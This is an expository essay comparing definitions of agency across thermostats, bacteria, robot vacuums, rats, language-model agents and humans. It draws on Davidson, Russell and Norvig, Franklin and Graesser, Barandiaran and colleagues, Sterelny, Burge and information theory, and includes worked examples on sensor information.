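# Types of agents and their capacities: how to compare organisms, software and robots

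## Why a single definition of "agent" is not enough

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity, which leaves open what counts as acting. A person who signs a contract acts, but current definitions differ on whether a bacterium acts when it swims towards sugar, or a thermostat when it switches on a boiler.

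Six systems span most of the disputed range. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims, and changes direction more or less often depending on the chemicals it meets. A robot vacuum cleaner drives around a floor, sucks up dirt and turns away from walls. A rat forages, learns its way through mazes and avoids food that once made it ill. A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) running in a loop with other software. That software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back as input and keeps some record of earlier turns. An adult human can do much of this and can also ask whether a goal is worth having.

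All six systems respond to their surroundings and change them, but they have little else in common. The rat remembers yesterday, while a simple thermostat keeps no record of it. The bacterium builds and repairs its own body, which no vacuum cleaner can do. The language-model agent can draft a month's schedule but has no body.

### The narrow notion: acting for a reason

Many philosophers have started with human agents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this to the contrast between reflexes, such as a knee jerk, and actions, which appear to have an aim and which people do for a reason.

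Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers published from 1963 onwards, laid the groundwork for what is now the standard theory. According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (his term for wanting, valuing, feeling obliged and the like) towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that the action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason and claims that it causes the action. He argues that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, someone who would like more exercise may take the stairs only to avoid a colleague in the lift. The wish for exercise would have justified the climb, but it does not explain it. Davidson holds that when we say someone acted because of a reason, the "because" is causal, and that nobody has offered a clear alternative.

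An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Davidson counts the man as its agent because he did it intentionally under at least one of them. The same test separates cases that look alike, such as three ways a man's coffee could end up on the floor. If he meant to spill the coffee, spilling it was his intentional action. If he meant to spill what was in the cup but thought it was tea, spilling the coffee was still his action, but not an intentional one. If somebody jiggled his hand, the spilling was not his action.

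In *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) restates the account as a necessary condition. A person does φ intentionally only if, for some property F, the person has a pro attitude towards actions that are F, believes that doing φ is F, and this attitude and belief cause the person to do φ. Speaks stresses that the condition is not sufficient, as Davidson's own example shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the very movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go intentionally. The attitudes therefore have to cause the action "in the right way", and explaining what that phrase means has been the most persistent problem for the theory.

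Of the six systems, only the human clearly qualifies. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires of the relevant sort require language, which rules out the rat. *Davidson on Believers* disputes this, arguing that the premises of his argument are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The language-model agent produces language fluently, but it is unclear whether anything in it amounts to a belief or a desire. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think it right to attribute these states wherever doing so yields successful predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to applying this view to artificial systems. For realists, who require internal states with the right representational content, the question is open.

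Pacherie (2026), in *Agency* (Cambridge Elements), argues that taking human intentional action as the paradigm makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. A bacterium lacks beliefs, desires and reasons, but so does a drifting grain of pollen, so listing what the bacterium lacks does not explain the difference between swimming and drifting. Defenders of the standard theory can reply that it was only ever a theory of intentional agency, one kind among several. This reply seems right, but it leaves the simpler kinds without any theory.

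### The broad notion: sensing and acting

Computer scientists needed a word that would cover the things they build. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, applies "agent" to anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, meaning motors, valves, screens or whatever else produces an effect. The mathematics is equally spare. If P* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and A the set of available actions, an agent function

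f : P* → A

assigns an action to every history of percepts. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides that follows the textbook, lists humans, robots, software robots and thermostats together as agents, and fills in the function for a toy vacuum cleaner. Its world has two squares. Its percept consists of its location and whether the square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. On a dirty square it sucks; on a clean one it moves to the other square.

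Nothing in f refers to wanting or believing, so a bacterium fits the scheme as easily as a person, and so does almost everything else. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* that every computer program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig might not mind, because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and say they don't mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser did want to separate agents from at least ordinary programs. They reviewed ten definitions then in use, asked of several whether a payroll program would qualify, and then proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later.

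A thermostat meets every clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition. It is part of a room, registers the temperature and switches the heating, and it does so for as long as it has power. The heating warms the air, which changes the temperature the thermostat later registers. Its agenda is to keep the room at the set temperature. Someone else chose that temperature, but Franklin and Graesser allow for goals that a designer has built in. They accept that their definition includes thermostats and bacteria, and treat this as a risk of proposing any definition.

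The payroll program reads hours worked and prints payslips. Even if we count the reading as sensing and the printing as acting, the program fails on feedback, because the payslips do not normally alter what it reads next, and on continuity, because it does nothing between runs until someone calls it. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might pass. Both spell checkers do the same job, so the job cannot be what makes something an agent.

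The clause about an agenda excludes very little. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George says, and conclude that even this agent pursues its own agenda, though they place it on the boundary. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on feedback and continuity to exclude ordinary programs, and these are easy to add. A payroll program that stays in memory, runs itself once a month and reads back the tax totals it wrote the month before would arguably satisfy the whole definition, but it would be strange if so small a change had made it an agent. Franklin and Graesser write that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, and they grant that the class they have defined is probably too large to be useful without further distinctions.

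Their test draws a plausible line among language models. A model that receives one question and returns one answer resembles the original payroll program. A model running in a loop with a code interpreter passes as a combined system if each command changes files that the model reads on its next turn. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent, that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, and that there is a gray zone between them. Companies draw the line at different places in that zone. In the definitions Bent collects, the AI developer Anthropic requires that the model direct its own processes and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain requires only that a model decide which step of an application runs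 next. A program in which a model picks one of two fixed branches meets LangChain's definition but probably not Anthropic's.

### Longin's dilemma

The definitions sort the six systems and the payroll program as follows, if one takes a realist view of beliefs and desires.

| System | Acts for reasons (narrow) | Senses and acts (broad) | Senses and acts over time, with feedback and an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
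| Thermostat | no | yes | yes |
| *E. coli* | no | yes | yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | no | yes | yes |
| Rat | no, if beliefs require language | yes | yes |
| Language-model agent | open | yes | yes |
| Adult human | yes | yes | yes |
| Payroll program | no | yes | no |

Longin (2020) presents this pattern as a dilemma in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Under the narrow notion, no artificial system is an agent, because its internal states get their content from the people who built it, and Davidson's account requires content that arises in the system itself. Under the broad notion, nearly all artificial systems are agents. Neither notion distinguishes one artificial system from another. Under either one, a robot vacuum cleaner is classified the same way as a language model or a system that learns new tasks, although it lacks the linguistic abilities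 of the first and the flexibility of the second.

Longin's premises are weaker than his conclusion. His example of a broad notion is the theory of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), under which an agent is a distinct individual that is the source of its interactions and regulates them by its own norms. He thinks programs trivially satisfy the condition about norms, since programmers give them goals. But by his own summary the system must generate those norms itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reads the theory as excluding artificial systems because it requires agents to have a metabolism. Longin doesn't need this example, as Russell and Norvig's definition is broad enough for his argument. The half of his argument about the narrow notion depends on realism about mental states and on a judgement about the systems of 2020. An instrumentalist would reject this half, but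 if we attribute beliefs wherever they help prediction, a great many systems count as agents and are again hard to tell apart. The narrow notion doesn't fit people very well either, since, as Longin remarks, most of what humans do in a day is automatic.

Longin proposes treating agency as a matter of degree, on a scale with discrete steps. The broad criteria are at the bottom, Davidson's are at the top, and stricter or looser sets of criteria are in between. He suggests the "minimal theory of mind" as a middle step. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly developed this theory to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others believe without a full concept of belief. A system at this step can work out which goal another's movements serve, registers the objects it encounters, and acts as if they were still where it registered them. Longin judged that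 ordinary rule-based and learning systems fell short, since nobody had designed them to attribute goals to what they observe, but that some future hybrid might succeed. It is unclear why this skill should mark a degree of agency, since a solitary animal could plan long routes to food without ever tracking another's goals. This objection applies only to the choice of step, so agency could still be graded.

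### Capacity and behaviour

A grading should compare capacities. A capacity is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and behaviour is what it does on a given occasion. Either can occur without the other. A rat that has eaten its fill may ignore a lever it has learned to press for food. A vacuum cleaner that turns at random may, on a lucky run, cover the floor as well as one that steers by a map, and only further runs would show the difference.

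Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light, because a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. One can also say that the robot keeps its capacity to steer by sight but lacks the light it needs to use it. This description seems preferable because the robot's status as an agent then does not change whenever the light is switched on or off. However, it requires any claim about a capacity to name the conditions under which the system would show it. For example, a language-model agent without its code interpreter can write a program but cannot run it, so "able to run programs" is true only of the model combined with that tool.

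Behaviour remains the main evidence for a capacity, but a single episode is weak evidence. The three coffee spills leave the same stain, so to tell them apart we have to ask what would have happened if the cup had held tea, or if nobody had touched the man's hand. Experimenters can ask the same kind of question about a rat or a robot by changing the conditions and watching whether the behaviour changes.

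### A threshold, an order or a profile

A definition of agency can set the minimum capacities a system must have to count as an agent. A thermostat meets the minimum Franklin and Graesser set in 1996 but not Bent's, which requires a lasting effect on the environment, goals pursued through planning in several steps, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. They agree about how thermostats work, but their definitions serve different purposes. Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest class that still leaves out ordinary programs, whereas Bent wants researchers to be able to compare evaluations of AI systems, and a class that included thermostats would be of little use for that.

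Longin's scale uses ordered types, each of which is supposed to include the capacities of the type below it. This gives more information than a threshold does, provided that capacities come in a fixed order. Franklin and Graesser's subclasses give some reason to doubt that they do. They include mobile agents (programs that can move from one machine to another), learning agents, and mobile, learning agents. A program can have either capacity without the other, so neither of the simpler classes ranks above the other.

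They also mention a classification that treats every feature as a separate dimension. Grading a system on each dimension without adding up the grades produces a profile. Bent combines the two approaches by setting a threshold for entry and then grading systems on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn. A profile can show that a rat is better than a language-model agent at finding its way through a physical maze but worse at writing a program. It doesn't show which of the two is more of an agent overall, so anyone who needs an overall ranking must decide how much each dimension matters for their purpose.

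## Minimal conditions: a boundary, a source of activity and a standard of success

Franklin and Graesser's definition assumes that there is a definite system, that it acts, and that its agenda is in some sense its own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object that most definitions of agency rely on terms like these without explaining them. They start from what they hope is an uncontroversial description, that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. From this they derive three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of changes in its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction by a standard of its own (normativity). They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for minimal agency.

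### Individuality

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent has to produce the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually making its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. A gas in a container does not, because only the container keeps it in one place. The distinction has to come from the agent because an observer can draw a line around anything. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer are one system, a "workplace", only because of the interest of the person who works there. Physical forces are not enough to define a system either. Gravity holds the planets together and fastenings hold a clock together, but what belongs to the clock as a clock depends on its use for telling the time.

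Their main argument is that the alternative leads to a regress. If a system is an individual only because an observer has singled it out, the observer must be an individual too, and if that requires another observer, the explanation never ends. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity is on loan from the people who recognise it, while an organism owns its identity.

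The regress shows that some individuals must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without help, but it doesn't show that every agent must. A thermostat could count as an individual because its owner treats it as one, and the regress would stop with her because she distinguishes herself. Excluding artefacts therefore requires a further premise. It is also debatable how far even an organism's boundary is independent of the observer.

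### Interactional asymmetry

Matter and energy flow both ways between an individual and its surroundings, so exchange alone does not make either side the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two accounts of what makes a system the source of an interaction.

On the energetic reading, the source of activity is whatever gathers and channels the energy. A swimming bacterium spends its own energy, unlike one drifting in a current. A gliding bird is a counterexample. The wind supplies nearly all the energy while the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, but gliding towards a target still seems to be something the bird does.

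On the statistical reading, a system is the source of activity if changes inside it precede and help predict changes in its surroundings. A counterexample is two people going over a cliff, one diving and the other falling. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second at the edge, so the statistics would probably not distinguish the dive from the fall unless someone could record many nearly identical cases.

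The authors therefore settle for a weaker idea than causing, which they call modulation. They write it as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the whole set of conditions that shape how each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third introduces an asymmetry because, during some interval T, the agent's own state changes p, which is part of Q. Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid ground, and then a sequence of muscle movements changes that condition by putting her in free fall. The same movements in the middle of a field would only produce a hop, so which action she performs depends on the context as well as the movement. An agent need not control the interaction all the time or supply most of the energy, so the gliding bird can still count as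 an agent.

A cell taking in water by passive osmosis fails this condition, and so does a kitten whose mother pulls it close to keep it warm. Both may benefit from what happens, but neither causes it. The paper acknowledges a weakness here. The modeller often decides whether to treat something as a condition that the agent alters or as one more variable coupled to it, in which case the asymmetry may be only a feature of the model.

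### Normativity

The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from a well-defined individual, who is their source, but they are not actions. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this is because the tremors do not succeed or fail by any norm that the person's organisation generates. An agent's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself, not just from an observer. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

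In an organism it comes from what they call precariousness. A cell's parts decay unless its own activity replaces them, so some conditions are good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the three conditions, renaming the middle one "causal asymmetry", and illustrates them with a protocell, a simple chemical precursor of living cells:

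A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. One turn of the cycle uses up one molecule of A and produces two, so the network makes more of what it needs to continue. It also makes M, the molecules that assemble into a membrane around it. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane bursts or disintegrates. The membrane also has to let food in slowly enough to avoid bursting and fast enough to keep the cycle running. The reactions can fail to meet these standards, which follow from how the reactions depend on one another. The protocell begins to act when its membrane adjusts the flow of food and waste in ways that keep the protocell going, or when it propels itself towards more food.

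A system has constitutive autonomy when its own activity produces and maintains it. Operational autonomy is the ability to carry on without step-by-step direction, and a machine can have it even if it doesn't maintain itself. *Defining Agency* includes constitutive autonomy in its full definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent must be a network of processes in which each process depends on and enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also depend on conditions in its environment, and change how it interacts with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

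A system can maintain itself without being an agent. A tornado is a pattern of moving air that helps to sustain itself, and it changes its surroundings. But when the weather changes it disappears, and, as Barandiaran points out, it can do nothing to survive. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports a related distinction by Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition. Di Paolo regards self-production as all or nothing, and adaptivity, the ability to compensate for worsening conditions, as a matter of degree. If he is right, these conditions set a threshold, but the systems above it can still be graded.

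### A cell, a thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner

The 2009 paper gives no verdict on thermostats or vacuum cleaners. Applied strictly, its conditions give roughly these results.

| Condition | Living cell | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | yes: makes its membrane and other parts | no: a manufacturer made it and fixed its limits | no, unless recharging counts |
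| Interactional asymmetry | yes: can swim or pump ions | only in a weak sense: switches the heating | only in a weak sense: steers and picks up dirt |
| Normativity | yes: can fail to keep itself going | no: the householder sets the temperature | no, unless recharging counts |

Strictly speaking, a source of activity requires a self-defined individual, and its modulation has to help maintain that individual. A thermostat seems to modulate when it closes its switch, because this changes the conditions under which the boiler and the room interact. But warming the room does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat continues to compare temperatures, and the failure harms only the people in the house.

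The vacuum cleaner is a harder case. Many models drive back to a charging dock when the battery runs low. They need charge to drive and must drive to the dock to charge, so each process would stop without the other. This comes close to the network in the definition, which doesn't require the processes to be chemical.

One reply is that a designer chose the battery level at which the robot turns back. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem enforcing a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the agent. However, some animal reflexes seem to work in much the same way, and the paper lists reflexes among its unresolved cases.

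A cell and a robot vacuum cleaner differ in how much of the system depends on its own activity. A starved cell eventually falls apart, while a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact and works again once somebody charges it. Recharging keeps the robot active but makes none of its parts. The difference could in principle be one of degree.

Another reason for caution about robots, according to Barandiaran, is that they need humans for their design and continued existence. He uses this only to explain why a theory of agency should not start from robots. Requiring agents to be independent would exclude too much, since a newborn kitten also needs its mother to stay alive.

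### Whose standard counts

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only self-producing systems have goals of their own. A cell's metabolism produces the enzymes that run it, and in general each structure that channels the cell's chemistry depends on others and helps to produce others. In this way the cell pursues its primary goal, to go on existing, which nobody gave it. An algorithm, according to Jaeger, always works on behalf of someone else. He grants that it may select among tasks without human intervention, but people supply its objectives, data and computing environment. He applies this even to language models, whose task he describes as finding correlations in very large datasets to complete phrases. He therefore calls "AI agent" a gross misnomer.

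This argument confuses where a goal came from with what depends on achieving it. Suppose chemists assembled a cell that was identical, molecule for molecule, to a natural bacterium. It would owe its existence and organisation to designers, but it would starve without food just as the natural one would. It would be odd to say that only one of the two had goals of its own. Jaeger can hardly say so, because he thinks artificial general intelligence requires agency and predicts that it will come out of a biological laboratory if it ever comes. His criterion must then be that the system's existence depends on its own activity. A language-model agent does not fall apart when it fails at its task, so his verdict on present systems still holds, but not because people gave them their goals.

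He makes a separate argument about hardware. He accepts that programs can reproduce self-producing dynamics, for example in cellular automata (grids of simple units that update by rules) and in systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. But digital computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the genome codes for enzymes needed to read the genome, so the cell's "program" helps build the machinery that runs it. Software does nothing comparable for the processor it runs on. For example, a language-model agent can edit its files, and perhaps its own code, but this does not make or repair its chips.

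Longin thinks AI systems already meet all three conditions. On individuality, he says that an observer can tell a system apart by its hardware or software, and that the system must be able to distinguish itself from its environment because it is programmed to interact with it. On asymmetry, he says that AI systems use computational resources, which satisfies the energetic reading. He adds that they can be the statistically significant reason for a change in the environment, but admits that this is somewhat problematic for systems that follow hand-written rules. On normativity, he relies on built-in goals, such as minimising errors or maximising a reward.

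Longin's case for individuality is weak. The textbook's toy vacuum cleaner interacts with its two squares of floor but has no way of distinguishing itself from them, let alone producing its own boundary. On asymmetry, Longin tests AI systems against the two readings that Barandiaran and colleagues rejected. His argument would be stronger if he used modulation, which many AI systems plausibly satisfy if one ignores the requirement that it help maintain them. On normativity, the two sides openly contradict each other. *Defining Agency* says that a system optimising an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency.

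The philosopher Luciano Floridi drops the requirement for an internal standard of success. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by him, summarises his view that AI is a radically new kind of agency, in which systems act effectively, solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi thinks AI refutes the assumption people have always made that acting intelligently requires being intelligent. He considers the distinction between the two important for design, governance and regulation. A regulator has some reason to adopt his usage, because a language-model agent's harmful action is equally harmful whether or not the system has goals of its own.

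Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including a 2023 paper by Floridi, assumes that artificial systems can act and does not address whether or how this is possible. The complaint is fair if "agency" is meant to name something that people and machines share. If Floridi uses the word to mean only having the kind of effects that skilled actions have, he needs little further argument, but then he has not shown that machines meet any of the three conditions.

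Barandiaran and Almendros, in *Transforming Agency* (2024), use the organisational view to look for a better description of language models than "agent" or "tool". They conclude that the architecture falls short of autonomous agency, in the sense of a system that defines and governs itself. In the right social and technical setting, however, a language model becomes an interlocutor or performs tasks, and it can operate the web through a browser. They also describe "midtended" agency, in which a machine's operations blend with a person's into a single intentional process. An example might be someone who accepts, rejects and changes a model's suggestions for completing her sentences until she can no longer say which ideas she started with. The intentions come from the person, but the model changes what she goes on to intend.

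Defenders of the organisational view leave open whether a system can complete tasks of many steps efficiently and automatically without genuine agency. They seem committed to saying that it can, because none of their three conditions (a boundary, a source of activity and a standard of success) concerns the length or difficulty of a task. A bacterium, for example, meets all three conditions even though it cannot complete a task such as booking a train ticket.

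### Is life necessary?

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that keep one another going might be chemical reactions, but also patterns of brain activity or habits. Egbert (2018) explored this possibility with a computer model in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*.

He simulated a simple robot whose sensors and motors were coupled to a medium that changes with use. At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor activity define a point in a space of possible combinations, and its behaviour traces a path through that space. Each path makes similar paths more likely in future. Some ways of moving can then become self-maintaining habits, because performing the habit returns the robot to situations where it performs the habit again, which reinforces it. A habit that the robot no longer performs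 loses this reinforcement.

Egbert argues that specific structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals under the 2009 definition, and that they can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their viability. The candidate agent is the habit, a pattern of sensing and moving. The simulated robot is more like the habit's habitat, since it would remain if every habit died out.

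If he is right, the definition can apply to something without a metabolism. That is some evidence against the view that life is necessary, but it comes from a single model in which a programmer wrote the rule by which repetition strengthens a habit. Saying that a pattern regulates its interaction, rather than merely persisting, also requires interpretation. Egbert examines this by comparing the model with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis, in which chemicals steer a bacterium's swimming. One form is metabolism-based, meaning that the steering depends on how well the cell's metabolism is working, and the other is metabolism-independent.

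The same difference makes the definition hard to apply to real bacteria. The 2009 paper's clear case of agency is a bacterium with metabolism-dependent chemotaxis. The paper leaves open how to classify behaviour that helps an organism but comes from a mechanism working independently of the rest of it. If a bacterium's receptors steer it towards a chemical whether or not it can feed on it, the bacterium has a standard of its own, but its steering does not respond to whether it is meeting that standard. Some *E. coli* behaviour may therefore be as hard to classify as the vacuum cleaner's trips to its dock.

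Tomczyk also concludes that an agent need not be alive as a whole. She argues that a person closely coupled with a computer can meet all three conditions as one extended system, although only the person is alive. But she concedes that the person is the part that fulfils the conditions. On that account, the computer extends what the system can do, but the system's constitutive autonomy comes entirely from the person, so the example doesn't show that agency can exist without life.

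### Facts and words

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone knew exactly how the systems worked. Jaeger and Longin both accept that people supply the objectives of present AI systems, and Floridi's view is compatible with this. Longin counts a built-in objective as a goal of the system, Jaeger does not, and Floridi classifies AI by what it accomplishes. They disagree about the meaning of "agent", and people can reasonably define it differently for different purposes. Someone studying the origin of life needs to distinguish a cell from a thermostat, but someone assigning liability for a failed software project may not need that distinction.

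Other disagreements are about facts. To test whether a system's activity maintains the processes that make it up, researchers can interrupt the activity and see what breaks down. Another factual question is whether networks of habits, or digital systems of some future kind, could regulate themselves in the required way. Jaeger considers a true artificial agent extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic framework. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever creates one, would be functionally indistinguishable from an organism without being biologically alive.

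The most testable disagreement is about what systems can do without goals of their own. Jaeger claims that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, at least where these abilities can be formalised. He claims they cannot use common sense, set and adjust their own goals, deal with ill-defined situations or create new representations of what they know. If he means that algorithms will fail at tasks requiring the abilities he says they lack, an algorithm that succeeds could prove him wrong. If he would call any success mere mimicry, he and Floridi disagree only about how to describe what machines can accomplish.

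## Perception and action: what a system can detect and what it can change

Systems that respond to their surroundings and change them can differ greatly in how much they detect and how much they change. Perception can be graded by the mechanism that links a stimulus to a response, or by how much information that mechanism transmits. Action can also be graded in more than one way.

### From a single cue to a decoupled representation

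*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises a set of grades for how organisms respond to their environments, which the philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) as part of an evolutionary history of belief. The simplest is a detection system, which ties one response to one signal. A cockroach runs when hair cells on its head register a gust of air, whether from a striking toad or a swung magazine. Such a mechanism needs few resources to build and run, but it is easy to exploit. Fireflies find mates by approaching the flash sequence of their own species, and some predators imitate that sequence to attract prey.

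A single cue works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple signals correspond reliably to what matters to the organism. In a translucent environment, this correspondence is complicated. Such an environment is hostile if other organisms complicate the correspondence because they gain from misleading the perceiver.

Robust tracking means using several cues to keep track of one thing. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which have to tell these eggs from their own. The warblers respond to an egg's size, colour and shape, to when it appeared, and to whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. They may therefore detect a cuckoo egg of the right colour because it appeared at the wrong time.

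Sterelny's other elaboration is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same information in different ways. An animal that registers a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on more warily, perhaps depending on its own condition. When an animal has both robust tracking and response breadth, Sterelny says it has decoupled representations, internal states that track features of the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. For example, a rat that has registered where food is might go there now, stay away because a rival is near, or ignore the food until it is hungry.

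These grades suggest two experiments. An experimenter can test for robust tracking by removing or falsifying one cue at a time and seeing whether the animal still responds correctly. She can test for response breadth by keeping the cues the same and changing the animal's condition, for example by feeding it first.

In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2009) objects that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, does not capture belief and that, properly understood, it is found throughout the multicellular animals. If so, the highest grade does little to distinguish animals from one another. Spurrett doubts that any real organism is a pure detection system. The grades probably work better for classifying mechanisms than whole animals, since one animal can have a fixed reflex for gusts of air and a much more flexible way of dealing with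 food.

### Registering a stimulus and perceiving an object

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering a stimulus. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his criterion is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same "despite significant variations in proximal stimulation", meaning variations in what reaches the sense organs. A white plate sends very different light to the eye at noon and at dusk, and its image is an ellipse when viewed at an angle, but a person still sees a round white plate.

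Constancy solves a problem of missing information. Many different objects could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the pattern alone does not determine which of them is there. On Burge's account, automatic processes in the visual system use the pattern to produce a perception of one definite object. These processes can make mistakes, as visual illusions show, so a perception can be accurate or inaccurate.

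Burge thinks an explanation of a thermostat is complete once we know how heat affects its sensor. In his view, saying that the sensor represents the temperature accurately or inaccurately adds nothing. He takes the same view of an amoeba's sensitivity to light. A rat does perceive in his sense, because mammals largely share the same kind of visual system. He is certain that constancies are sufficient for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary. Finding no constancies in an animal would therefore be weaker evidence against perception than finding some would be for it.

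Burge's line does not match any of Sterelny's grades. An animal could have size constancy but respond in only one way to everything it sees, or it could combine sight, smell and timing without constancy in any one sense.

Some philosophers deny that there is a sharp line between perception and simpler sensing. On the view that Burge attributes to Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, a sensory state is accurate when it helps the organism fulfil a biological function, so even an amoeba's states can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge replies that an inaccurate state can be useful. A predator detector that goes off too often misrepresents the situation, but it might still benefit the animal if all the running made it stronger and more agile. Millikan's side could answer that the exercise is a side benefit, and that the detector's function is still to go off when a predator is near. Burge denies this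 because he thinks natural selection favours useful responses, not detection as such. The two sides disagree about whether detecting something can itself be a biological function, but researchers can test for constancies without settling that question.

### Measuring what a sensor picks up

Mutual information measures how much a sensor reading reveals about the state of the world. Let X be the state and Y the reading. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone looks, measured in bits:

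H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the state is known. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be dirty or clean, and a vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor is right 90% of the time in either case. Both readings are then equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The sensor therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the floor. A perfect sensor would carry 1 bit, and one that was right half the time would carry none.

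Robust tracking can improve on a single sensor. If three such sensors make errors independently and the robot follows the majority, it is right 97.2% of the time, and by the same calculation the majority result carries about 0.82 bits. In a hostile environment the errors may not be independent, and a mimic that fools all three sensors at once removes the advantage.

The result also depends on how common each state is. If only one floor in a hundred is dirty, the original sensor carries about 0.025 bits, and only about one "dirty" reading in twelve is correct. The base-rate fallacy is judging a reading by the sensor's accuracy while ignoring how common the state is. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* argues that Sterelny's account of reliability, in its full generality, involves this fallacy where a tracking state is tightly linked to a behaviour. The paper defends his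 account for behaviour that is not tightly linked to a tracking state, given a suitable evolutionary model.

A sensor that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows its error rate can reverse its readings. Mutual information measures how closely readings vary with states, not whether they are accurate. This is one reason to distinguish it from Burge's criterion. In *Perception*, Burge likewise distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information theory explains.

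### Repertoire, efficacy and operational autonomy

A system's repertoire is the set of actions it can perform. The textbook's toy vacuum cleaner has only four. Counting actions can be difficult because different movements can have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These movements have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in each hand counts too.

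Efficacy is the extent to which a system can change its surroundings without someone else acting for it. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Dung treats efficacy as one dimension of agency and grades it by how much a human has to do. A system that only gives information for a human to act on, such as a language model without tools, has no efficacy. A system has low efficacy if a human monitors, corrects and assists it as it acts, and high efficacy if it can act successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores low on efficacy but high on the other dimensions.

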